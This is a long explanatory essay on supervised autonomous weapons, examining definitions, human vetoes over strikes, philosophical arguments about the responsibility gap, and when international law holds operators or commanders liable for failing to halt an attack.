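# Human control and commanders' accountability for weapons that can be halted before they strike

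## Weapons a human can stop, and the terms used for them

A supervised weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a human watches and can halt it. Those in service mostly protect ships, vehicles and bases from missiles, rockets and aircraft that arrive too fast for a crew to respond to each one manually. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that own such defences and observed that there had been little argument about their legality over decades of use.

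Many ethicists, lawyers and officials fear that a weapon acting entirely on its own could kill the wrong people and leave nobody morally or legally responsible. A supervised weapon seems to avoid this problem, because a commander who could have stopped an unintended attack but did not can be held responsible. But that responsibility depends on how realistic the chance to intervene was, which the field's usual terms make easy to overlook.

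### The steps of an attack

An imaginary warship, simpler than any real one, has an automatic missile defence. Its radar searches the sky, and software compares whatever the radar finds with a description of an incoming missile. When an object matches, a console shows it to the operator and a countdown begins. The ship fires at the end of the countdown unless someone stops it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, mentions two similar systems that navies carry, the Phalanx gun and the Aegis combat system.

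One attack by the ship runs like this:

1. Detect. The radar picks up an object. Nobody has a decision to make yet, though someone earlier switched the system on and chose where the ship would sail with it running.
2. Track. The software follows the object and works out its course and speed. From here on, an attentive operator can see it on the console.
3. Classify. The software labels the object a missile, an aircraft or something harmless. An operator who happens to know that an airliner is due on that course can correct a wrong label.
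4. Select. The object becomes a target. On this ship the software makes the choice and starts the countdown. With a different setting, the operator would choose.
5. Fire. The operator can say no until the countdown ends. Saying yes makes no difference, and neither does saying nothing, since the ship fires either way.
6. Guide. The interceptor steers itself towards the target. Some modern weapons accept an order to abort in flight; many do not.
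7. Strike. It is too late for this target, but the operator can still shut the system down before it picks another.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, as UNIDIR reports, divides the sequence differently, into four "critical functions": acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. For the question of blame, what matters is the time available to intervene, which runs from when a human can first see what the weapon is about to do until the last moment when a halt still works. On the warship, this period starts at the earliest when the track appears on the console, and more realistically when the countdown starts, because until then the object is one track among others. It ends when the ship's gun fires or, if the weapon is a missile that accepts an abort order, somewhat later.

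### Semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous

Most discussions start from the definitions in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets American policy on these weapons and the conditions for designing and approving them. The department first issued the directive in 2012.

The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software may do nearly everything else, including finding and identifying potential targets, alerting the operator to them, ranking the selected targets, timing the shot and guiding the munition in its final approach. A particular formation of enemy tanks would count as a specific group. "Any tank of this model" is too broad, so a munition that searches for one falls outside the definition.

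An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This class includes supervised weapons, which the directive calls "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems". They are designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive's glossary has no separate term for an autonomous weapon that nobody can halt after activation, but such a weapon is commonly called fully autonomous. UNIDIR cites the Harpy, a munition that loiters over a wide area, as a mobile weapon already in service that operates without a person approving each target. A weapon like this counts as supervised if its crew keeps a working link through which to stop it, and as fully autonomous otherwise.

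The directive has not settled what "autonomous weapons" means. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) writes that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has shown that people still cannot agree on the term, but thinks updating the definitions would be enough.

A second set of terms, set out in War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, describes the same weapons by where the human stands relative to a "loop" of machine action. With a human in the loop, the machine works for a while, then stops and waits for human input. With a human on the loop, the machine can do the whole job alone, but a person monitors it and can intervene if it fails. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these labels to semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons,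 respectively.

American policy does not require a "human in the loop", although officials and world leaders keep saying it does, as Michael Horowitz, who once ran the Pentagon office in charge of the directive, complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a human can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Dropping the word "human" from the definition of an autonomous weapon in 2023 made no difference, because the directive still defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

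Paul Scharre, writing on Just Security in 2014, described the move from in to on to out of the loop as one in which the machine gains freedom of action and humans lose direct control. This fairly describes who chooses the target, but it does not reliably show whether anyone can stop the attack. The word "semi-autonomous" misleads people on this point. The directive counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, including those that lock on to a target only after launch, provided crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will have only the chosen targets in view when it switches on. The definition does not require that anyone be able to call the missile back, and Horowitz and Scharre note that some such weapons cannot be recalled. So a pilot may pick out a target, launch at it, see a bus pull up beside it, and have no way to stop the missile. On the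 warship, by contrast, the operator can stop the shot even though nobody aboard chose the target.

Of the three kinds, only the supervised weapon is defined by a human's power to halt it. That definition concerns design, so a ship still qualifies when its operator is asleep or its console has frozen. It also allows some damage before the operator steps in. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*, summarising Horowitz and Scharre's categories, describes a weapon on the loop as one that can fire without approval while a human can stop *future* firing. If the warship has mistaken an airliner for a missile, the power to prevent a second shot does not protect the passengers from the first. A halt bears on blame for a particular attack only if it comes before that attack takes effect.

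### Consent and veto

A human can control whether a weapon attacks through consent or veto. Under consent, the weapon attacks only if a human approves, while under veto it attacks unless a human stops it. If the operator does neither because they are unsure, distracted or still thinking, the attack goes ahead under veto but not under consent.

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, opens an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point with an imagined case in which the two get mixed up. A Reaper drone detects what it classes as enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and sends its operators a request to authorise a strike. With three seconds of good strike conditions left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone has received neither approval nor rejection, but it fires and kills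 six noncombatants.

Trabucco is concerned that arguments over the operator's last few seconds distract from choices that designers and planners made much earlier. The case also shows how an operator can mistake a power to veto a strike for a requirement that they consent to it. A request for authorisation suggests that nothing will happen without an answer, and an operator who believed that would have good reason to take the full fifteen seconds. If told that silence counts as permission, the same operator might have rejected the strike at once and thought about it afterwards. It would be hard to judge the operator's silence without knowing which arrangement the operator thought was in force.

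The same weapon can operate under more than one arrangement. The directive refers to systems with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. The warship could have one setting in which it fires only if the operator approves, and another in which it fires after a countdown unless the operator stops it. Someone other than the operator usually chooses the setting.

### Operator and commander

The operator sits at the controls and can usually halt the weapon directly. The commander decides to use the weapon, sets its limits and is accountable for the operator's actions. The U.S. Department of Defense distinguishes between these roles but requires everyone who authorises or directs a weapon's use, or operates the weapon, to act with appropriate care and within the law of war.

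The division between deciding to use force and carrying it out predates autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre note that commanders already answer for decisions to use force that other people carry out. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, the platoon's snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Although Ramos had not fired a weapon himself, he immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

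The warship's captain is in a harder position than Ramos, who approved one engagement based on reports about it. The captain approves a mode of operation once, perhaps hours before any object appears on the radar. In supervised defences, according to Horowitz and Scharre, humans exercise control by setting the rules of engagement, deciding to activate the system, and watching it in real time so they can turn it off when it no longer suits the situation. The commander makes the first two decisions, but the monitoring usually falls to the operator, who may be junior and may have had no part in either decision. "The commander failed to stop it" can therefore describe different faults, if they are faults at all. The captain may have stood at the console and let the countdown run, relied on an operator who froze, or picked a setting under which no operator could have reacted in time.

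### The accountability gap and "meaningful human control"

An accountability gap is a situation in which a weapon does serious wrong and no person can fairly be held responsible. Horowitz and Scharre describe how one might arise when a weapon that complies with the laws of war whenever it works properly malfunctions and strikes the wrong target. None of the people who designed, tested, built and deployed it chose that target, and perhaps none of them did anything culpable. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made this worry central to the case against fully autonomous weapons. Supervision seems the natural remedy because it restores a person who could have stopped the weapon.

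"Meaningful human control", now the most common term for sufficient human involvement, came from Article 36, a British campaign group. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) was a reply to the British government, which had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. The group found this promise hard to reconcile with a 2011 note in which the Ministry of Defence called it only "a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and held that this could be entirely legal. Article 36 argued that requiring only "human control" rules out very little, since somebody always sets a few parameters before a mission. It asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks. This would require that the people responsible have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, that a human operator start the attack by a positive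 action, and that those who assess the information and carry out the attack be accountable for the result.

A veto fits the second requirement poorly. Trabucco concludes that supervision alone is, by definition, not positive action. Switching the system on could count as positive action by the captain, but only if everything the ship shoots at afterwards belongs to a single attack. Anticipating this argument, Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each call for timely consideration.

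Horowitz and Scharre, both then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wanted a standard that weapons in ordinary use could pass. They proposed three components:

- Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know of the target, the weapon and the context.
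- The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

The first component excludes a case borrowed from earlier writers, in which a person in a room presses a button whenever a light comes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human fires the weapon but knows nothing about what the shot will do.

Horowitz and Scharre deliberately left the power to halt an attack off their list. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of these weapons, had demanded a means of rapidly suspending or aborting any attack. Horowitz and Scharre answered that nobody could call back a projectile in flight before modern, advanced weapons arrived, so the demand would condemn whole classes of weapons that everyone accepts. This is a good answer for thrown rocks and fire-and-forget missiles, whose users choose the target before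 release. It is weaker for the warship, because the software chooses the target and a human can influence that choice only by stopping the shot.

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) lists a capacity for timely intervention among the elements of human control. It ties this capacity to accountability, in that it should be possible to identify people who could have intervened but did not. The paper also allows that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another machine might intervene, which leaves open how much a human supervisor has to be able to do.

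That uncertainty affects even what the weapon is called. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The Pentagon's definition of a supervised weapon depends on whether the weapon's design lets an operator step in. If the warship's countdown is too short for anyone to understand what is on the screen, the Pentagon could class the ship as a supervised weapon while Human Rights Watch classes it as fully autonomous.

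## The moral argument that a power to halt keeps someone responsible

Arguments over what to call the warship are partly about who is to blame for what it does. Robert Sparrow's philosophy article *Killer Robots* (2007) argues that once a weapon really chooses its own targets, nobody can fairly be blamed for what it does. Defenders of supervised weapons reply that somebody could have stopped the attack. How strong that reply is depends on what the person watching knew and could do.

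### Why nobody seems to be to blame for a fully autonomous weapon

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It attacks for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because it malfunctioned or misread its orders. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged.

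The programmers are at fault only if they were negligent. If they warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sent it into battle anyway accepted that risk. If the weapon learns from experience, its choices may come to depend more on what it has encountered in the field than on its original program. Blaming the programmers then would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

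The commanding officer is a better candidate, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison might hold if the new weapons were merely unpredictable. But they are supposed to choose their own targets, so the officer's orders influence but don't fully determine what they do. The more the weapons decide for themselves, the more blame falls on the officer for decisions outside the officer's control.

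The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Anyone responsible for a crime is a fit subject for punishment, and he holds that punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that could move other people to sympathy. He knew of no weapon, built or planned, that came anywhere near being able to suffer like this. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be responsible themselves.

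He holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for the decision treats them like vermin, and that their families deserve to know who decided and why. He accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame for an accident in war, so a weapon fails his test only if its nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. He concludes that fully autonomous weapons wrong either their victims, because nobody answers for their deaths, or the officers who have to answer for things they could not control.

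Sparrow's argument does not apply to most weapons now in service. It concerns machines that learn, and that form and revise something like beliefs and desires of their own. He put the guided weapons of 2007 in the same class as artillery, and the warship, whose software compares radar tracks with a stored description, probably belongs there too. He also conceded that requiring an operator to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. He doubted that the requirement would last, because combat is getting too fast for people, enemies will attack the communication links, and a country that does without oversight will have an advantage over one that keeps it. His concession covers operators who must approve each strike, so defenders of supervised weapons still have to show that the power to veto a strike also avoids the problem.

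### The reply, premise by premise

The reply can be set out in steps, where the "supervisor" is the operator or the commander, whichever of them was in a position to act:

1. The supervisor could foresee that the weapon was about to do something wrong.
2. The supervisor could stop it.
3. The supervisor had a duty to stop it.
4. The supervisor did not stop it.
5. So the supervisor is responsible for failing to stop it.

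Premise 1 is a knowledge condition and premise 2 a control condition, the two tests that most theories of moral responsibility apply. Even if the officer lacked control over the machine's choice, the argument holds them responsible for their own inaction, which they did control. Similarly, a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown is responsible for staying in the chair, though not for the current. The captain's position is worse than the lifeguard's because the captain also switched on the weapon that did the harm.

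Miller (2025), a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, separates prospective responsibility, for what someone ought to do, from retrospective responsibility, for what they did or failed to do. In his account, someone who fails to act on a prospective responsibility is retrospectively responsible for that failure. He adds that responsibility differs from blameworthiness. An operator who froze after thirty hours awake may be responsible for the omission but deserve little blame. Criminal courts apply their own tests to omissions, and Human Rights Watch has argued that the commander of a fully autonomous weapon would seldom be criminally liable under those tests.

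Premise 1 can refer to knowing that the system makes mistakes or to knowing that it is making one now. Everybody aboard the warship may know that its software sometimes mistakes an airliner for a missile. That gives the captain a reason to think hard before switching the system on, but it gives the operator no reason to stop one shot rather than another. The operator needs evidence that this particular object is an airliner, and that evidence has to come from somewhere other than the console, which labels the object a missile. Sparrow raised a similar problem about fighter pilots whose displays use AI to turn radar data into icons for friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but if the icon is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame for acting on it. However, the premise covers what the supervisor could have known as well as what they actually foresaw, so it would apply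 to an operator who had the airline timetable to hand and time to check it.

"Could stop it" is also ambiguous. An operator who cannot tell airliners from missiles can still save every airliner by aborting every shot, but few people would call that a real chance to prevent the mistake, since the same policy would leave the ship undefended. Blame depends on the ability to stop the weapon for the right reason, so premises 1 and 2 have to be true at the same moment. Suppose an abort works only for the first eight seconds after the countdown starts, and the operator needs twelve to find out that the object is an airliner. The operator then finds out four seconds after it is too late to abort.

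The duty in premise 3 comes from the operator's role. Miller argues that institutions create moral duties by creating roles, so an armed force can close some responsibility gaps by redesigning its roles so that someone clearly has the duty. The duty must be to stop wrongful attacks, not simply to stop the weapon, because if the object really is a missile, an abort may kill the crew. Miller assumes that shutting a weapon down leaves its users no worse off than if they had never activated it, but that could still leave them undefended against a missile ten seconds away. An operator who cannot tell whether an attack is wrongful therefore cannot tell what the duty requires.

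Premise 4 is less simple than it looks, because an operator's silence can result from different failures, and more than one person may have kept silent. Miller treats responsibility within a chain of command as joint, so that each person is responsible for their own part and, together with the others, for the outcome. He defines a joint action or omission as one in which each person intentionally acts or holds back for a shared end. A crew who agree to let a doubtful shot proceed meet this definition, but a captain and an operator who each thought the other was watching do not. If those two are to blame, it is because each neglected their own duty.

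### Three kinds of supervised weapon

Miller divides supervised weapons by what people can do with their veto. In every case, before the mission, commanders decide to deploy the weapon and choose a class of targets, such as all enemy combatants in a given area. During the mission, the software picks individual targets from that class and attacks them after a delay, during which people can override it. An analyst can overrule the choice of target, an operator can overrule the firing, and a commander may be able to do either.

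With some of these weapons, overriding is practicable for every target, and the analyst, operator and commander have enough time and information to make "morally informed, reasonably reliable judgements" about each one. All the premises of the reply can then be true. The operator, perhaps jointly with the commander, is morally responsible for the lethal force and its foreseeable consequences, and the armed forces may also hold them to account for it.

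With other weapons, people can stop the whole engagement but cannot judge each target. Miller's example is a naval vessel under attack from a squadron of crewed aircraft, in a part of the sea with no civilians. Only software can pick out and shoot at so many attackers in time. A person can still call off the engagement at any point, above all just before the shooting starts. Miller sees no moral need to judge each aircraft separately. He holds the operator, and perhaps the commander, morally responsible both for failing to override the software when they should have and for overriding it when they should not have. The software might still mistake an ally's squadron for the enemy's, but that would be one large mistake, and a person deciding whether to let the engagement begin has some chance of catching it. The commanders who decided to use the weapon are jointly responsible for the outcome,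 good or bad.

The hardest case has a single attacker, such as a suicide bomber about to bring a hugely destructive bomb into a city. Again, only software is fast enough. An analyst or operator can physically override it, but has no time to make an informed judgement. Here Miller thinks morality does demand such a judgement, because civilians are close by and the shot is likely to harm some of them. He even supposes that the software is probably wrong about the attacker. If it is right, though, holding fire would lead to far more innocent deaths than shooting. As an invented example, suppose that shooting would kill 20 bystanders, and that there is a one in ten chance of a real bomb that would kill 10,000 people. Holding fire would then lead to 1,000 deaths on average.

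He calls this an acute moral dilemma whose right answer may vary by setting, and he accepts that deploying the weapon could be justified. In the naval battle he blames an operator who fails to override, but in the bomber case he holds responsible only the commanders who jointly decided to deploy and use the weapon. This fits the premises of the reply, since the operator has a button but no way to know when to press it. Blaming the operator anyway would make them what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

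A ship can move between these situations in an afternoon with the same equipment. Its operator has a veto over an engagement with a mass of aircraft far from land, but cannot use it sensibly near an airport when one fast object is closing in. So the presence of a human supervisor does not settle who is responsible for a given attack.

The case of the bomber also leaves it unclear what the veto contributes. If responsibility rests on the decision to deploy, commanders would be just as responsible for a weapon that nobody could halt. Miller largely accepts this. He thinks that officials and commanders who deploy a weapon they knew or should have known was unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does, and that there is arguably no moral responsibility gap at all. He wants to prohibit fully autonomous weapons because they are not under meaningful human control, and he finds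 it hard to see why anyone would leave out an override they could include. Some uses of an override require little judgement about targets, such as shutting down a weapon that has, in his word, gone "haywire".

### When the supervisor does not understand the weapon

A supervisor might have plenty of time and still not understand what they are seeing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that being present and able to intervene is not enough for control. A person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the morally important part. They may also lack the psychological capacity to respond well in the circumstances, or misjudge what the system can do. The two philosophers warn that blaming people who lack the relevant kind of control is unfair and may also fail in court.

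Their own account starts from "guidance control", an idea that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed for ordinary human action. Roughly, people control what they do if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons, so that a good reason to act otherwise could have changed what they did. This does not require that their actions be free of outside causes. It therefore leaves room for someone to stay responsible after handing part of a task to a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the idea into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

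- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- Tracing: it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must have a proper moral understanding of what is going on.

It makes sense to apply tracking to the warship and its operator as one system, and to ask whether the attack would have stopped if the target had been an airliner. The software alone does not track that reason, so the system does so only if the operator would have noticed in time and aborted. A good abort button doesn't help if the operator would have noticed too late. Tracing requires somebody who understood both the weapon and the moral stakes. An operator with a morning's training may not be that person, but the captain may be.

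A system can therefore meet one condition and fail the other. A captain might switch the system on in a busy air corridor, knowing that nobody will be able to stop a mistaken shot. The ship then fails the tracking condition, but the captain is clearly to blame. Alternatively, a crew might use software that almost always spares airliners but have no idea how it does so. That system may track the relevant reasons well and still leave nobody responsible for its rare mistakes.

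Supervisors need a working knowledge of when the weapon goes wrong and how they would notice, but requiring them to understand the software's inner workings would be asking too much. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to find its targets. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A soldier who knows this knows to keep it away from building sites, even if they can't explain how it processes the radar signal. If supervisors lack this kind of knowledge, part of the blame may go to whoever put them at the console.

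### Limits set before launch

Wood's main claim is that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can stop, provided they set the right limits before they launch it. Some of these limits are physical. A weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Others restrict when and where a weapon is used. For example, users could send the anti-tank weapon out only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery. Users can also give a weapon a list of markings that identify things it must never attack, or have it fire only when several sensors agree.

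Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", where people define the rules that the weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. For Wood, control over the policy loop is enough to make someone responsible. If a soldier wants every armoured vehicle in one grid square destroyed and launches a weapon that can do this, the soldier is using the weapon to carry out their own will. If it hits a bulldozer that the soldier knew might be there, the soldier is responsible, much like one who throws a grenade into a building that may have civilians inside. Armies already accept anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and fire-and-forget missiles on this basis.

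On this view, a person in the loop can even have less control. Wood contrasts weapons that extend their users' will with systems onto which people offload it. The main example of offloading is software that recommends targets for humans to approve. People tend to go along with the machine because it makes its recommendation first. The same criticism can be made of a supervisor who watches the warship's software pick targets and has got used to its being right.

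Wood also rejects the tracking condition, arguing that people can control a device that does not respond to moral reasons, such as a thermostat. If an office is too cold for a visiting colleague with a medical condition, the thermostat's owner is at fault for forgetting to adjust it, but nobody would say that it was out of the owner's control. International law does not require a weapon to respond to reasons either. The argument seems right about blame, since users can be responsible for failing to allow for what their tools cannot do. It is a less convincing reason to drop tracking altogether, because the visitor still ends up in a cold room, and somebody able to turn up the heating at the time would have prevented that.

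The more that can change after launch, the less advance limits can replace the power to halt. Wood points out that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, and accepts that users must take more precautions as the time and distance between release and impact grow. A bullet flies for about a second, but the captain may leave the warship's defences on for hours. Limits set in the morning make the captain answerable for mistakes that were foreseeable then. If nobody could have predicted that an airliner would divert across the ship's path that afternoon, only someone who can still intervene could be at fault for letting the ship shoot at it.

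Wood's argument also conflicts with Sparrow's less than it seems to. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and assumes users who act in good faith and know their weapons well. The remaining weapons are close to the class that Sparrow was already willing to treat like artillery.

### Responsibility for the decision to deploy

If limits set in advance can make someone responsible, that person may not be the supervisor. Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that responsibility lies with the commander who decides what to entrust to the weapon, and that this follows from how armies already treat human soldiers.

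Schieman draws on the case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Green had earlier told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Green was to blame for the murders, but Schieman argues that his superiors were also to blame for leaving him armed in a post for which he was obviously unfit, and that they would have been negligent even if he had never killed anyone. A commander has to judge whether those who will do the killing, human or machine, can be trusted to do it within moral limits, and judging this badly is a moral failing even when the commander intends no harm.

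The same reasoning applies to the Captor, a sea mine that the U.S. Navy brought into service in the late 1970s. It waited underwater, listened for the sound of a Soviet submarine, and launched a torpedo at it. Like any such system, it was bound to make some mistakes. Schieman argues that naval commanders were responsible for them because they decided where, when and how to lay the mines. As weapons become more capable, commanders should treat them somewhat as societies treat teenagers, giving them less freedom than they seem able to handle and guarding against the worst that could happen. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers then supports the opposite conclusion, because an adult who cannot control a child's choices can still decide not to give the child a rifle.

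Schieman answers the charge that this is unfair to commanders with "so much the worse for fairness", since command has always been a heavy burden. But Sparrow asked whether anyone could *justly* be responsible, and an answer that gives up on fairness does not meet that challenge. The argument from negligence does better, because commanders control their own judgements about what to deploy. However, it does not cover a commander who tested the weapon, chose the place carefully, and was unlucky. Perhaps nobody is to blame for a death in such a case. Sparrow allowed for accidents like that, so the disagreement is about whether they would be occasional or typical of the weapon.

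The power to halt a weapon can also affect the decision to deploy it. A captain might judge it safe to run the warship's defences near an air corridor because an operator will be there to catch mistakes. If the operator never had time to catch any, that assumption was false, and a captain who could have checked it is to blame for relying on it, even if nothing went wrong at the console.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

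*A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski, 2023) examines a proposal that Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made with careful but unlucky users in mind. Taddeo and Blanchard suggest that the people who design, develop and deploy a weapon should knowingly accept moral responsibility beforehand for whatever it does, including effects that nobody could have predicted. They call this a "moral gambit" because the person who takes it hopes that nothing will go wrong and agrees to answer for it if something does. They would allow the gambit only for weapons meant to be non-lethal, and want institutions to back it with training, audits and ways of putting mistakes right.

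Such an agreement might make it fairer to blame someone for an outcome they did not control, but only if they accepted responsibility willingly and knew what they were accepting. Similarly, someone who guarantees a friend's loan cannot fairly object when the bank asks them for the money. A captain who could have left the system off may meet this condition, but an operator whom the captain orders to the console probably does not. Accepting responsibility also does not give either of them more time to act.

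Chomanski doubts that armed forces would hold the responsible person to account. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and, on the recommendation of two senior commanders, punished nobody. Amnesty International had complained in 2014 that American military justice depends on commanders, who have little reason to pursue cases that might call their own conduct into question. Because humans carried out the Kabul strike, the lack of punishment had nothing to do with a machine choosing the target, and it illustrates how someone can be morally responsible for a death without having to answer for it.

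Chomanski warns that if armed forces did enforce responsibility, officers who feared blame for using a weapon, but not for leaving it unused, might hold it back when it would have saved lives. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, say its officials are too cautious because people blame them for approving a harmful drug but not for delaying a useful one. In the early 1980s, an FDA team was ready to recommend a new form of insulin after four months, when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. A supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

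Chomanski writes about the decision to deploy, but the same incentives would affect a person with a veto. An operator who expects to be punished for every airliner shot down, but not for a missile that reaches another ship, has a reason to abort whenever in doubt. Miller's rule for the naval battle avoids this incentive, in principle, because it holds the operator responsible for both a wrongful halt and a wrongful failure to halt.

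## When the law holds a commander liable for not stopping an attack

An officer who lets an attack go ahead can deserve moral blame without being guilty of a crime. To convict, a court needs an offence that covers failing to act, and proof of what the officer knew at the time. International law imposes a duty to stop unlawful attacks, but breaking that duty is not itself a war crime, so prosecutors need another legal basis for charging the officer.

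### The duty to call off an attack

The duty to stop an attack comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. Article 57(2)(b) requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that it has special protection, as hospitals do. They must also do so once they can expect the attack to harm civilians out of proportion to its military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but a similar duty exists in customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

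The duty to halt an attack falls on people, not the weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, states that human commanders and combatants must judge whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful, and remain accountable for those judgements. It also says that almost all autonomous weapons now have an operator who watches in real time and can intervene, so there is usually someone who could have a duty to halt the attack.

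On the warship, the duty to cancel an attack could fall on the captain or the operator. Article 57 places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which points to the captain, but it doesn't limit the duty to cancel in this way. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that lawyers have read the duty to cancel as binding the people who carry out an attack, including the operator of an autonomous weapon. That reading seems to cover even an operator who only watches the attack when, as on this ship, no one else is in a position to cancel the shot.

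The duty depends on what somebody has noticed, because it applies only when the problem "becomes apparent". An operator who sees that the target is an airliner must abort, but one who never looks at the screen learns nothing that would trigger the duty. Other parts of Article 57 partly cover the inattentive operator, since they require forces to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to check their targets.

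Neither Protocol I nor the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to neglect these precautions. The state may be responsible for the breach. To convict someone, a prosecutor must show either that the person committed a war crime by failing to act or that the person is liable, as a commander, for a subordinate's crime. If neither can be shown, the armed forces may punish the person for negligence under their own rules.

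### Committing a war crime by doing nothing

The treaties describe war crimes as acts, such as "launching" an attack or "directing" one against civilians. An operator who lets a countdown run out has done neither in the ordinary sense. But most national legal systems treat failing to prevent a harm as equivalent to causing it if the person had a legal duty to prevent it, as when a parent lets a child starve. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2020) applies this idea to people who supervise weapons. Someone in charge of a dangerous thing, such as a weapon, can have a duty to protect others from it.

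Article 86 of Protocol I obliges states to repress grave breaches, which the protocol treats as war crimes, when they result from a failure to act by someone who had a duty to act. The Rome Statute is less clear about liability for failing to act. Its drafters deleted a general provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what the deletion implies. Bo reports the lawyer Knut Dörmann's view that failing to suspend an attack is a war crime only to the extent that it shows an intention to attack civilians.

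A commander's liability for failing to stop an attack also depends on how each treaty defines the crime. Protocol I requires that the attack cause death or serious injury, and an omission can contribute to a death. The Rome Statute criminalizes directing or launching the attack regardless of its result, and it is harder to see how a commander could do either by failing to act.

Even where a failure to act can be a crime, the accused must have been able to do what the law required. *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2023) concludes that an ability to supervise, intervene and stop the attack should be a precondition of liability in at least some of the likely cases. Bo quotes the lawyers Marco Sassòli and Anne Quintin, who hold that formal authority matters less than "who possesses the practical possibility to take precautions" and who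 knows the risks. The moral argument has a similar requirement, that the supervisor could foresee the wrong and stop it. A commander who had formal authority to veto an attack but no practical ability to stop it would therefore be hard to prosecute for failing to do so.

The prosecutor also has to prove a state of mind. The possibilities for the warship's operator run from worst to least bad:

- The operator recognises an airliner and wants it destroyed. This is intent, and it satisfies both treaties.
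- The operator has nothing against the passengers but is practically certain that the object is an airliner, and lets the ship fire. Both treaties cover this as well.
- The operator thinks the object may well be an airliner and lets the ship fire anyway. This is recklessness. Lawyers generally read Protocol I's word "wilfully" as including it, but the ICC has interpreted the Rome Statute as excluding it.
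- The operator ought to have realised that it was an airliner but did not. This is negligence, which is not enough for this crime under either treaty.

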